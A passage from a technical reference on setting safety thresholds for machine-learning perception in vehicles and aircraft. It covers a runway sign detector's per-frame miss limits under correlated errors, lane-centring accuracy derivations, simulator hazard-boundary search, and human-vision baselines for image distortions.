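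The weights can be wrong too. On the first dataset, about 90% of the missed cars that Kaul and colleagues' method rated as critical were outside the car's path. The method considers which collisions are physically possible but ignores lanes and maps. Kaul and colleagues recommend it for finding failures that deserve a closer look but advise against using it for safety certification.

Methods for identifying critical objects also give different results. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several on simulated accidents. Time to collision, the most widely used method, identified only 3% of the critical pedestrians, although almost every pedestrian it flagged was critical. A related measure, time to accident, identified 97%, but only 9% of the pedestrians it flagged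 were critical. A model trained on labelled examples did much better, with an F1 score of 0.94 across all road users.

That result is less impressive than it looks. No standard definition of a critical object exists, so the researchers created the labels from existing measures and predicted paths. The model may largely have learned to reproduce those choices. They also tuned its decision threshold on the test data, which tends to inflate the score. A safety case that uses a weighted measure must therefore justify the weights as well as the threshold. Otherwise, a manufacturer could choose weights that suit its own detector.

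### Trading misses against false alarms

Any score that combines misses and false alarms contains an exchange rate between them. The F-beta score makes this rate explicit:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Here recall is treated as β times as important as precision, and β = 1 gives the F1 score. At a decision threshold of 0.3, the stop-sign detector in the first section had a recall of 98% and a precision of 80%. At 0.8, its recall was 90% and its precision 95%. The higher threshold has the better F1 score, 0.92 against 0.88, but with β = 2 the lower threshold scores better, 0.94 against 0.91. The right value of β depends on how much harm a missed sign and a needless stop would do on the roads in question, so test results cannot determine it.

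In the BSI example, Hawkins has the developers choose a Pareto-optimal model, meaning that any candidate with fewer misses has more false alarms, and vice versa. Several candidates can be Pareto-optimal, so the developers still have to consider how each kind of error would affect the vehicle. Paterson and colleagues conclude that a single value can rarely define safe performance. If misses, false alarms and position each have a separate limit, all applied at the same decision threshold, a very good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another.

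A component that can signal doubt needs at least two measures as well. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two that count only confident answers, as the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong and the share it gets right. A model could reduce the first to zero by never being confident, but the car would then keep slowing down or stopping. In one set of tests on German traffic signs, some methods gave confident correct answers for over 80% of images and confident wrong answers for under 0.1%.

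The best trade-off also depends on how the vehicle responds. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) simulated an automatic braking system that failed to detect children. Switching to a larger model and adjusting the decision thresholds reduced the misses but caused more unnecessary braking. The larger model also raised mAP from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late for pedestrians at short distances. They attribute this to the extra 1.6 milliseconds the model needed for each image. A car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 cm in that time, so the late braking probably had another cause. However, even a much longer delay would not change the mAP score.

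They then changed the braking instead of the model, so that the car braked gently from a detection confidence of 30% and fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from every run to 2 runs in 25. A false alarm that causes gentle braking is less dangerous than one that causes an emergency stop, so the designers can accept more false alarms to get fewer misses.

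## Deriving a threshold from a risk target: a runway sign detector

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives a per-frame requirement for an aircraft component, whereas AMLAS and the BSI guide only illustrate one. A camera films the ground ahead while the aircraft taxis. A neural network checks each image for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas, such as a one-way taxiway or a road that crosses the aircraft's route. When the component confirms a sign, a controller alerts the crew. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the alert.

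Aviation practice assigns failure probabilities only to hardware, but Pai assigns one to the network too, for much the same reason as Kläs and colleagues. For a network that only decides whether a sign is present, this probability equals the generalisation error, the expected error rate on new inputs. An engineer can therefore take a failure probability from the safety assessment and apply it to the model as an error rate.

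### From flight hours to signs

Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the alert only helps when they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore classifies failure of the alert as minor, which allows 10⁻³ failures per flight hour. The same network could need a much stricter target in another role. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a related system and notes that its developers would have to meet one of the two strictest assurance levels in aviation if its output steered an autonomous aircraft.

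A fault tree then divides the target among the ways the alert can fail, including a fault in the cockpit warning system, random hardware failures and the component failing to confirm a sign. The unit changes twice between the risk target and the threshold.

| Event | Limit | How the limit follows |
|---|---|---|
| The alert malfunctions | 10⁻³ per flight hour | Target for a minor failure |
| The component fails to confirm a sign | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight | Share from the fault tree |
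| The component fails to confirm a sign | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation | Adjusted for 2 signs per flight and a 4-hour flight |

If the detector has a 2 × 10⁻⁴ probability of missing each sign and encounters two signs in four flight hours, it misses an average of 10⁻⁴ signs per flight hour. Missed signs may therefore account for a tenth of the alert's target.

Pai labels the last figure "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others. The arithmetic fits a limit per sign. This is the same as a limit per taxi operation if the aircraft passes one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back. If the figure applied to a whole flight with two signs, the limit for each sign would be only 10⁻⁴.

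### Twelve frames in just over a second

The network outputs a hit or a miss for each image separately. A processing step collects 12 successive results and confirms the sign if at least 6 are hits, in any order. It therefore fails to confirm the sign if 7 or more are misses.

The number 12 comes from the aircraft's speed and brakes. The example assumes a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), a pilot who reacts in 3 seconds, a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a first detection no farther than 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres during the reaction time and needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the component to confirm the sign. Twelve frames in that time is about 10 frames a second.

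This window depends heavily on the assumed deceleration. At half that value, the aircraft would need 86 metres to react and stop, so even an instant detection at 85 metres would come too late. No level of recall could compensate, so the safety case has to justify the braking assumption before it addresses the network.

### The binomial calculation

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in any one frame. If the frames are independent and p is the same for all of them, the number of misses M follows a binomial distribution, and the probability that the component fails to confirm the sign is

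P(M ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of 12. For a different rule, with k hits required out of n frames, the sum runs from n − k + 1 to n.

With p = 0.1, each pattern of seven misses and five hits has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. There are 792 such patterns, which contribute 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ in total. Patterns with eight or more misses add 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The total probability is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. It reaches the limit when p is about 0.124.

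Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, so the network must have a recall of at least 0.9 on test images that contain a sign. The higher figure, 0.124, becomes the limit on the true miss rate. The gap between the two allows for the difference between the measured and true miss rates, and it also determines how many test images the developers need. The margin disappears if the aircraft passes more signs. On a flight that passes ten, the limit per sign falls to 4 × 10⁻⁵, and a miss rate of 0.1 is slightly too high.

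One of the derived requirements does not fit the rest. Pai also limits the share of misses within a group of 12 frames to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. That allows two misses but not three, although the confirmation rule tolerates six. If an assessor applied the limit to every group, a network that met all the other requirements and missed exactly 10% of frames, independently, would exceed it in about 11% of groups, or one sign in nine.

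The recall requirement depends on the confirmation rule, so designers can relax one by tightening the other. The limits below all correspond to the same 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. (Pai reads limits of 0.087 and 0.177 for the outer two rules from a graph, and both are slightly too loose.)

| Hits required | Misses that defeat the rule | Highest miss rate per frame | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 8 | 0.172 | 82.8% |
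| 6 of 12 | 7 | 0.124 | 87.6% |
| 7 of 12 | 6 | 0.083 | 91.7% |

Requiring 5 hits instead of 7 lets the developers use a network that misses twice as many frames, but it then takes fewer false detections to trigger an alert.

Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) chose the first of these rules in an earlier study of the same system, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. They required 5 hits and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per frame. They used a Poisson distribution, an approximation to the binomial that works best for rare events. The binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for their combination, twice the limit. Pai also corrects their fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. An alert can be missing while every part of the system is working, because the network did not detect the sign.

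The frame requirement depends only weakly on the risk target. If the alert's failure counted as major, the target would be 100 times stricter, but the permitted miss rate p under the 6-of-12 rule would only halve, from 0.124 to about 0.06. A failure takes seven misses, so its probability varies roughly with the seventh power of p. On this calculation, a mediocre network can meet a demanding target if the component collects enough frames. All of that benefit comes from multiplying the probabilities of separate misses, which is valid only if the misses are independent.

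### When misses come together

Failures in the 12 frames are unlikely to be independent, because the frames show the same sign, in the same light, through the same camera, within about a second. Between 85 and 66 metres, the sign's apparent size grows by less than 30%. The network does not use earlier frames, so nearly identical images will usually produce the same answer. If it fails on a faded sign in the first frame, it will probably fail in the twelfth.

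A beta-binomial model can represent this. Each sign has its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and misses in different frames of the same sign are independent given that probability. The more the miss probability varies between signs, the higher the correlation between misses in any two frames of the same sign. For example, with a mean of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.2, the beta distribution has parameters 0.4 and 3.6. The figures in this table are this reference's own calculations for the 6-of-12 rule, with an average recall of 90% in every row.

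| Correlation between frames | Signs that the component fails to confirm | Multiple of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.018% | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.22% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.81% | 41 |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 130 |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 360 |
| 1 | 10% | 500 |

At a recall of 90%, the component meets its limit only if the correlation is below about 0.011. At a correlation of 0.2, the network would need a per-frame recall of about 99.86%. The difference between Dmitriev and colleagues' rule and Pai's is small by comparison. At a correlation of 0.2, their combination would fail on 4.4% of signs, so both sets of requirements miss the target by a factor of more than 100.

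Collecting more frames does not solve the problem. If misses were independent, requiring 12 hits in 24 frames would reduce the failure probability to less than one in ten million. With a correlation of 0.2, the failure probability of any rule that requires hits in half the frames would never fall below about 2.3%, however many frames the component collected, because some signs are too hard for the network to detect that often.

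The same point holds without the beta distribution. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so dirty or oddly lit that the network never detects it. This adds about 0.1 percentage points to the average miss rate, too little for most tests to detect. But the component fails on at least one sign in 1,000, which is five times the limit of one in 5,000.

None of the studies discussed here measured the correlation for runway signs, so 0.2 is an assumption. The model also simplifies by giving every pair of frames the same correlation, when neighbouring frames are probably more alike than distant ones. Evidence from other tasks suggests that a value near 0.01 would be exceptional. For a robot that searches for objects indoors, *ERA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between errors in distance estimated from camera positions 18 to 50 centimetres apart. Averaging two views removed 3% of the error, compared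 with the 29% it would have removed if the errors had been independent. The 0.87 figure does not apply directly to the runway sign detector, because it describes distance errors rather than missed signs and because the aircraft moves about 1.5 metres between frames.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes for road vehicles that images taken less than 1 metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 metres. On that assumption, the 19-metre window contains two or three nearly independent images of the sign instead of 12. Even that may be too many, because dirt on a sign is present in every image, however far apart they are taken.

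Some misses do last only a frame or so. *Albireo* (2026) describes "detector flicker", in which a detector briefly loses a still-visible object because of motion blur, a passing obstruction or a change of light. A vote over 12 frames easily tolerates such misses. But *Following the Flow* (2026) tested detectors for small moving objects and found that several produced hits in bursts, with short periods of frequent hits between long periods with few hits.

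How missed detections are spread over time can matter more than how many there are. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle ahead in more frames made collision-free runs more common, but only until it was detected in about 75% of frames. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much stronger effect throughout.

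Engineers have met the same difficulty before. *Persistent self-supervised learning principle* (2016) uses a similar formula for a flying robot approaching an obstacle, but notes that successive images are unlikely to be independent. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) derives a collision probability for a car whose laser-based detector must find a stopped car ahead. The car's tracking software drops an object after 9 consecutive misses, and a crash becomes possible after 5 more, so the paper calculates the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses both limits.

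Their detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames in ordinary scenes. If those misses were independent, the chance of nine in a row would be about 3 in a trillion. So if such a system ever loses track of a car, the cause is almost certainly a run of related misses, which the binomial calculation leaves out.

Salay and colleagues consider independence reasonable for typical cars, but expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will keep missing it. They therefore use different formulas for different causes of error. Position errors caused by rain may vary from frame to frame, while errors caused by a car's reflective paint persist. For the runway detector, the developers would use a binomial calculation for clean, well-lit signs and set a separate limit on the share of signs that the network cannot read at all. This would give them a more useful target than a single recall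 figure, although they would have to identify the hard signs first.

A second neural network would not restore independence either. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between their errors. The lower values came from pairs trained on different images, and changing the network's design made almost no difference. If two networks each miss one sign in 100, both would miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.57, both would miss about 57 in 10,000. Different views of the same object reduced the correlation further, but not enough to treat the errors as independent. The tests used small images of letters, digits and everyday objects, so correlations between full-scale detectors could be higher or lower.

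### Specification without verification

Pai accepts that successive frames are correlated, so the binomial model's assumption of independence fails. Pai defends the model on the grounds that it is used only to specify requirements, not to verify them. Testers must use data with realistic correlations and check both the network against its recall of 0.9 and the component against the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. If the network misses whole signs, the per-sign test will reveal it, regardless of the formula used to set the recall figure.

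This protects the safety case, provided that someone tests the component per sign. A component that passes this test on representative approaches is good enough, even if an earlier design assumption was wrong. However, a recall of 0.9 is still not a safety threshold, because a network can reach 0.9, or even 0.99, and still fail on far too many signs. The recall figure therefore provides almost no evidence that the component meets its target.

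Pai goes further and calls the requirements "the tolerable worst-case", arguing that random misses lie between perfect detection and a network that misses every frame. That does not make random misses the worst tolerable case. At an average miss rate of 0.1, independent misses with the same probability for every sign are the best case, unless misses are spread unusually evenly within each approach. If some signs are harder than others, failures become more likely, because the failure probability rises so steeply with the miss rate that a few hard signs add more failures than the easy signs remove.

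The recall requirement is still useful for ruling networks out. Because the independence assumption is so favourable, a network with a recall below 87.6% will almost certainly fail the test per sign, and its developers can reject it without filming any approaches. They can use a recall of 0.9 as a quick first filter during development, but if they treat it as the goal, they may discover only after choosing the network and the camera that the component misses one sign in 40.

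The argument then depends on the test per sign, and a test of 12,000 frames from 1,000 approaches is closer to 1,000 observations than to 12,000. Showing a failure rate as low as 2 in 10,000 this way takes many separate approaches. Showing that the correlation is negligible may not reduce the effort, since Gottschalk and colleagues calculate, for two redundant networks, that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. A manufacturer without enough recordings will be tempted to offer the recall figure and the binomial formula instead, which Pai explicitly rules out and an assessor should also reject.

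### False alarms and look-alike signs

The derivation covers only approaches where a No Entry sign is present. Pai leaves false detections to future work and admits that omitting them makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. A false alert also counts as an alert malfunction, so false alerts must fit within the same limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ over a four-hour flight.

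Suppose the network reports a sign in 5% of frames that contain none (an invented figure), independently from frame to frame. With ten minutes of taxiing at each end of the flight, the component processes about 1,000 separate groups of 12 frames. The 6-of-12 rule would then produce about 0.011 false alerts per flight, nearly three times the limit for all the alert's failures together. The 7-of-12 rule would reduce this to about 0.0005, but a network with a recall of exactly 90% would then fail to confirm 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, also nearly three times its limit. No choice of rule would satisfy both limits, so the developers would need a better network, even though this one meets the recall requirement.

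As with the phantom stop signs, the calculation fails if false detections occur in consecutive frames. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) attributes most of its system's reduction in false alarms to checks over several frames. But it also mentions fire detectors that respond to clouds and steam, and a cloud stays in view for much longer than 12 frames.

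Pai assumes that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign, which removes the most obvious source of persistent false alarms. But real airports have other mandatory signs with white markings on a red background, including those at holding positions. In the indoor robot experiments, *ERA* attributed 97% of the moments when stopping would have been a mistake to the robot picking the wrong object. Checking across several views helped, but near the goal the robot had still picked a wrong object in 11.5% of the steps that passed the checks.

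Look-alikes can also hide misses. The component counts detections without tracking individual signs between frames, so if the network mistook a nearby holding-position sign for a No Entry sign six times, the component would confirm a No Entry sign that the network never detected. The crew would get a correct alert for the wrong reason, and a tester who recorded only whether the alert came on would count the approach as a success.

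## Deriving thresholds from control error, simulation and human vision

Pai's runway detector only has to report whether a sign is present, so its threshold is a miss rate. Many components output a quantity instead, such as the position of a lane line, and a small error in it may do no harm. Engineers then need to know how large an error the vehicle can tolerate, and for how long. They can calculate this from the vehicle's geometry and steering, or search for it in a simulator. For some visual tasks, they can also measure how well people perform on the same images and require the component to do as well.

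### From lane position to consecutive frames

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives limits for a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A learned model finds the lane lines in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

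The risk target is a probability of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour that the car leaves the safe part of the road. Perception's share of this is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹, based partly on published failure rates for automated vehicle components. Perception fails if the estimated lateral position is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. When the model finds no lines, the tracker extrapolates from earlier ones for up to 0.94 seconds, or 94 frames. The camera therefore takes 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

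A centred car has 0.95 metres free on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the 0.66 from the safe drivable area but leave the full calculation to a later paper. Their requirement also allows an error to exceed 0.66 metres by any amount, as long as it ends within 143 frames (1.43 seconds). If their assumed maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² applies sideways, a car that steers hard towards a wrong lane centre covers the 0.95 metres in 0.8 seconds, well before that time limit. The requirement needs a second limit on the size of short errors, or evidence that the controller does not respond to sudden jumps.

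### From consecutive frames to accuracy

Shahbeigi and colleagues next convert the limit on consecutive frames into a minimum accuracy for the model. Because errors in successive frames are related, they assume that the chance of an error grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame. They also assume that the probability of failure over 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. From this they calculate that the error rate per frame, P, must be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973.

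They do not print the formula, but this reconstruction reproduces their result:

P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Each factor should be the probability that one more frame is wrong, given that all the earlier ones were. At P = 0.027, however, the factors exceed 1 after the 75th frame and the last is about 27, so they cannot all be probabilities. If the factors are capped at 1, the permitted error rate rises to about 0.24. An error is then certain to continue once it has lasted about 30 frames, so a limit of 94 frames would give the same result as a limit of 143.

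The table applies other assumptions to the same limit. Only the 0.027 and 0.973 come from Shahbeigi and colleagues.

| Assumption about errors in successive frames | Highest error rate per frame | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Growing by 5% a frame, up to certainty | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Growing by 5% a frame, without a cap | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| One error always lasts 143 frames | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |

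The required accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how errors persist, but Shahbeigi and colleagues cite no measurements for the factor of 1.05. They treat the last row separately. If a particular input always causes a lasting failure, developers must eliminate the failure before release. If they find such a failure during validation, they must repeat the safety process.

They also lower the required accuracy from the calculated 0.973 to 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. They call 0.889 a practical lower bound, chosen by balancing the calculation against other safeguards in the vehicle and the results of offline validation. No calculation connects those safeguards to the figure. If the tracker or controller can compensate for the extra errors, it belongs in the fault tree with its own probability of failure, like the map in the shuttle example. Otherwise an assessor cannot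 tell whether 0.889 was derived from the safeguards or chosen because the model achieved it.

### Recall, precision and squared metres

Shahbeigi and colleagues also require a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. They derive these from limits on how often the model may be wrong (2.7% of frames) and how often it may report no line (79.8%). They assume that errors grow when calculating the 2.7% limit, but calculate the 79.8% limit as the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which treats frames as independent. Applying the growth formula to both would lower the 79.8% limit to about 8%.

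Together, the three resulting requirements allow an error rate more than three times the calculated limit of 2.7%. Suppose a model exactly meets the recall and precision requirements on images with 1,000 lane lines. It finds 910, misses 90 and reports about 5 that do not exist, so its accuracy is about 0.906 and its error rate about 9.4%. Images without lines would raise the accuracy, so any model that meets the recall and precision requirements also meets the accuracy requirement of 0.889.

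The last requirement limits the mean squared error in the position of correctly detected lines, averaged over the left and right lines in each image, to "less than 0.66 m". A squared error has units of square metres, so the position limit of 0.66 metres does not carry over directly. If the model places both lines 0.8 metres too far to the left, the mean squared error is 0.64 m² and the model passes, although the estimated lane centre is off by more than 0.66 metres. The model would fail under a limit of 0.44 m², the square of 0.66 metres.

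The earlier steps are more useful than the final numbers. A limit on lateral error over a period of time describes a cause of lane departure, and testers can check it on recorded drives without choosing a growth factor. An accuracy figure can then serve as a quick filter during development, as recall does for the runway detector. The limits apply only to the conditions for which they were derived, and Shahbeigi and colleagues plan to repeat the derivation for other parts of the operational design domain.

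### Searching a simulator for the hazard boundary

Lane centring is simple enough to analyse mathematically. In town, the effect of a wrong detection depends on the traffic and on how the prediction, planning and control software responds, and there is no known formula for it. Engineers can instead feed errors to the complete driving software in a simulator and observe which ones lead to danger.

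Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, look for the combinations of component behaviour and driving scenario at which a vehicle changes from mostly safe to too often unsafe. They do not expect a sharp boundary, because pedestrians in their simulator move at random and two nearly identical detector outputs can lead to different driving decisions. They therefore call a region unsafe if more than a chosen share of its combinations break a safety requirement. In their experiment, the share was 10% and the requirement was that the car stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front.

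Their method, MLCSHE, generates the object detector's output itself instead of running the detector being studied. This output consists of up to two objects that move steadily across the image. Eleven numbers describe each object: its type, the times at which it appears and disappears, and the edges of its box at the start and end. Another seven describe the scenario, including the road, weather, time of day and density of pedestrians. Even with only two possible values for each of these 29 dimensions, there would be over 500 million combinations, and each simulation takes about five minutes.

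MLCSHE reduces the problem by evolving scenarios and detector outputs as two separate populations:

1. It creates ten random scenarios and ten random output sequences.
2. It pairs every scenario with every output sequence and simulates each pair. In later rounds, each scenario and each output sequence meets at least the few that the method has saved from the other population.
3. It records whether the car came too close to the vehicle in front.
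4. It scores each pair by how close the share of unsafe results among similar pairs is to 10%. Each scenario and each output sequence then takes the score of its best pair.
5. It saves the best member of each population and up to two random ones that differ enough from it. It breeds new members by mixing and randomly changing good ones, and returns to step 2.
6. When the simulations run out, it lists the pairs that lie close to the boundary and differ sufficiently from one another.

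The score in step 4 also accounts for uncertainty. If L and U are the ends of a confidence interval for the share of unsafe results nearby, the score is the larger of |U − 0.1| and |L − 0.1|, divided by 0.9. A low score means that the pair is probably near the boundary and that the search has run enough simulations around it to make the interval narrow.

Sharifi and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator on Pylot, an open-source driving system that has also run on a real car. They compared the method with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves scenario and output as one unit. Each method ran ten times, with 1,300 simulations per run. The table shows the average number of distinct boundary pairs, where two pairs count as distinct if they differ by more than 20% of the greatest possible distance.

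| Highest score that counts as "close" | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.15 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 82.0 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

The genetic algorithm did better at the strict setting of 0.03 because it ran many simulations in one small area. At 0.05, MLCSHE's advantage has a p-value of 0.049, which is above the 0.01 significance level that Sharifi and colleagues set. From 0.10 upwards, the advantage is large and clear.

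The two loosest settings, 0.15 and 0.20, can count pairs that are far from the boundary and miss pairs that are on it. With a 95% confidence interval, a pair with 16 similar pairs around it, all of them safe, scores 0.11 and so counts as close to the boundary at both settings. Some of the 101.6 pairs may therefore lie far inside the safe region. A pair with 2 unsafe results among 20 neighbours, exactly the 10% that defines the boundary, scores 0.22 and does not count. The row for 0.10 excludes all-safe cases like the first one, and there MLCSHE still found three times as many pairs as the genetic algorithm.

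### What the simulator has to get right

The search sets the detector's output directly, so the boundary does not depend on how realistic the simulated camera images are. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes a similar argument, from work on automatic emergency braking, that photorealistic simulation may not be essential if the simulated errors have the right characteristics and probabilities.

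The simulator still has to model the physics and the traffic accurately. If the simulated car brakes better than the real one, or simulated drivers leave larger gaps than real ones, errors that would cause a crash on the road look harmless, and the boundary wrongly allows them. Sharifi and colleagues tested one driving system against one safety requirement in one simulator, all in urban driving, so their experiment cannot show how much the boundary would move with a different simulator.

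The form of the errors also matters. In early trials, objects moved unrealistically when the search could choose their position in every frame, so Sharifi and colleagues let it choose only the start and end of each path. This excludes detections that flicker on and off and the irregular runs of misses that caused difficulty for the runway detector. The search may still invent outputs that no real detector would produce. Sharifi and colleagues reply that a vehicle will never reach those parts of the boundary. This is reasonable for a monitor, but such outputs use up simulations and do not help to set an acceptance threshold.

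The search also doesn't estimate probabilities. It finds errors that would be dangerous, and developers must then measure how often their own detector makes similar ones. The boundary does remain valid when they retrain the detector, because it describes the rest of the vehicle, but a change to the planning software or the brakes would invalidate it. Sharifi and colleagues intended the boundary mainly for monitors, and *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) presents it alongside a second method that forecasts safety violations while the vehicle operates.

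Engineers who only want to know which kinds of error need a limit can use a simpler experiment. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) added six fixed types of error to the information that perception passes to the driving software. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with errors. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in the direction of objects significantly raised the odds of a collision. Drift in the position of objects did not significantly raise those odds, but it reduced the smallest distance to other vehicles.

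Counting only collisions would have made position drift look harmless at this junction, but recording the smallest distance revealed a loss of margin that might matter with faster traffic or a wet road. The choice of error model also limits which thresholds a team can derive. According to Nascimento and colleagues, some earlier models of perception error start from objects that exist in the scene, so they can remove or shift an object but cannot produce a phantom. Such models cannot be used to set a threshold for false alarms.

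### Requiring what people can see

A simulation shows which errors the vehicle tolerates, but not how much fog or blur its detector should handle. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed basing that limit on human vision. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the component's decision either.

They first needed a scale for the amount of change, so they defined visual change as one minus an existing measure of image quality that closely tracks human opinion. A value of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means no visual information remains. They did not use a brightness setting as the scale because brightening may help a dark photograph but hides detail in a pale one.

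They then showed about 2,000 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each image contained a car. They tested eight kinds of distortion, including frost, blur and noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and distorted images for each kind and five people for each image. For each kind, they sorted the results by visual change and looked for the point where human accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. That point became the upper limit of the range a component must tolerate. Within the range, the component's average accuracy must be at least as high as on undistorted images. A second requirement, which needs no correct labels, is that the component must give the same answers after distortion as before.

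The limits were specific to the images. Hu and colleagues repeated four distortions on a second collection, CIFAR-10, whose pictures are very small and look blurred even before distortion.

| Distortion | Limit for ImageNet photographs | Limit for CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text uses 0.8 instead of 0.87. The limits stayed stable with only 60% of the images from one collection, so a company can reuse its own results for new images from the same camera and the same kind of road, but it could not use these figures for a windscreen camera.

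The limits also depend on the number of participants in the experiment. With fewer participants, human accuracy has to fall further before the drop becomes statistically significant, so the apparent human tolerance is wider and the requirement on the component is stricter. A safety case should instead state how large a drop in human performance matters, and the experiment should have enough participants to detect it.

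None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. For some, this is weak evidence of a problem. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 99.5% of the original images and 99.1% of those with added noise. Because of the uncertainty in that test, it would have had to be about one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones to pass, but it could not have exceeded its clean accuracy by more than half a point. Other failures were real. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast of the small CIFAR-10 images changed.

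The requirement is relative, so it is not enough on its own. Hu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a model that passes despite being right on only a third of the original images and a third of the brightened ones. Averaging over the whole range can also hide failures near its upper end. A developer would need to add an absolute limit on misses and derive it from the risk target or a simulation.

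### From a pass mark to a comparison with people

Several of the same researchers extended the work two years later in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). They tested 14 distortions with 7,718 people, who now chose among 16 categories. They plotted performance against visual change for people and for each model, instead of looking for one point at which human performance drops. One index measures how far a model falls below people, as a share of the area under the human curve. A second index separately measures how far the model exceeds people, so beating them at some levels of visual change does not improve the first index.

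No model available at the time matched human accuracy over the full range of any distortion, and the gap was largest for blur. On noisy images, the best three of 21 models gave more consistent answers than people across the whole range, and they were more accurate than people when noise had removed more than about 85% of the visual information. Further training on images from the full range narrowed the gap. It raised one standard model's average accuracy on blur like that of frosted glass from 47% to 65%.

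Shen and colleagues also found that people responded to four kinds of noise in much the same way, and to five kinds of blur in much the same way, so one human experiment can serve a whole group instead of a single kind. Models can respond differently to two kinds of noise that look alike to a person, so testers still have to run the model on each kind.

Both experiments test crowd workers who see a photograph for a fifth of a second. The short exposure makes the comparison with a neural network fairer, but drivers watch a scene develop and can slow down when unsure. The distortions are also limited to changes in pixels, and this measure of visual change does not cover changes in geometry, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a van.

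Railways offer a more direct human baseline. Under EU approval rules, an applicant can show that a risk is acceptable by comparing it with that of a similar system already in use. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that a human train driver qualifies as such a system. They published 711 measurements of professional drivers who sounded a horn in a simulator when they saw a cube on or beside the track. The data include reaction time and distance to the cube, but not how many cubes the drivers missed, so they can support a limit on reaction time but not yet one on missed obstacles.

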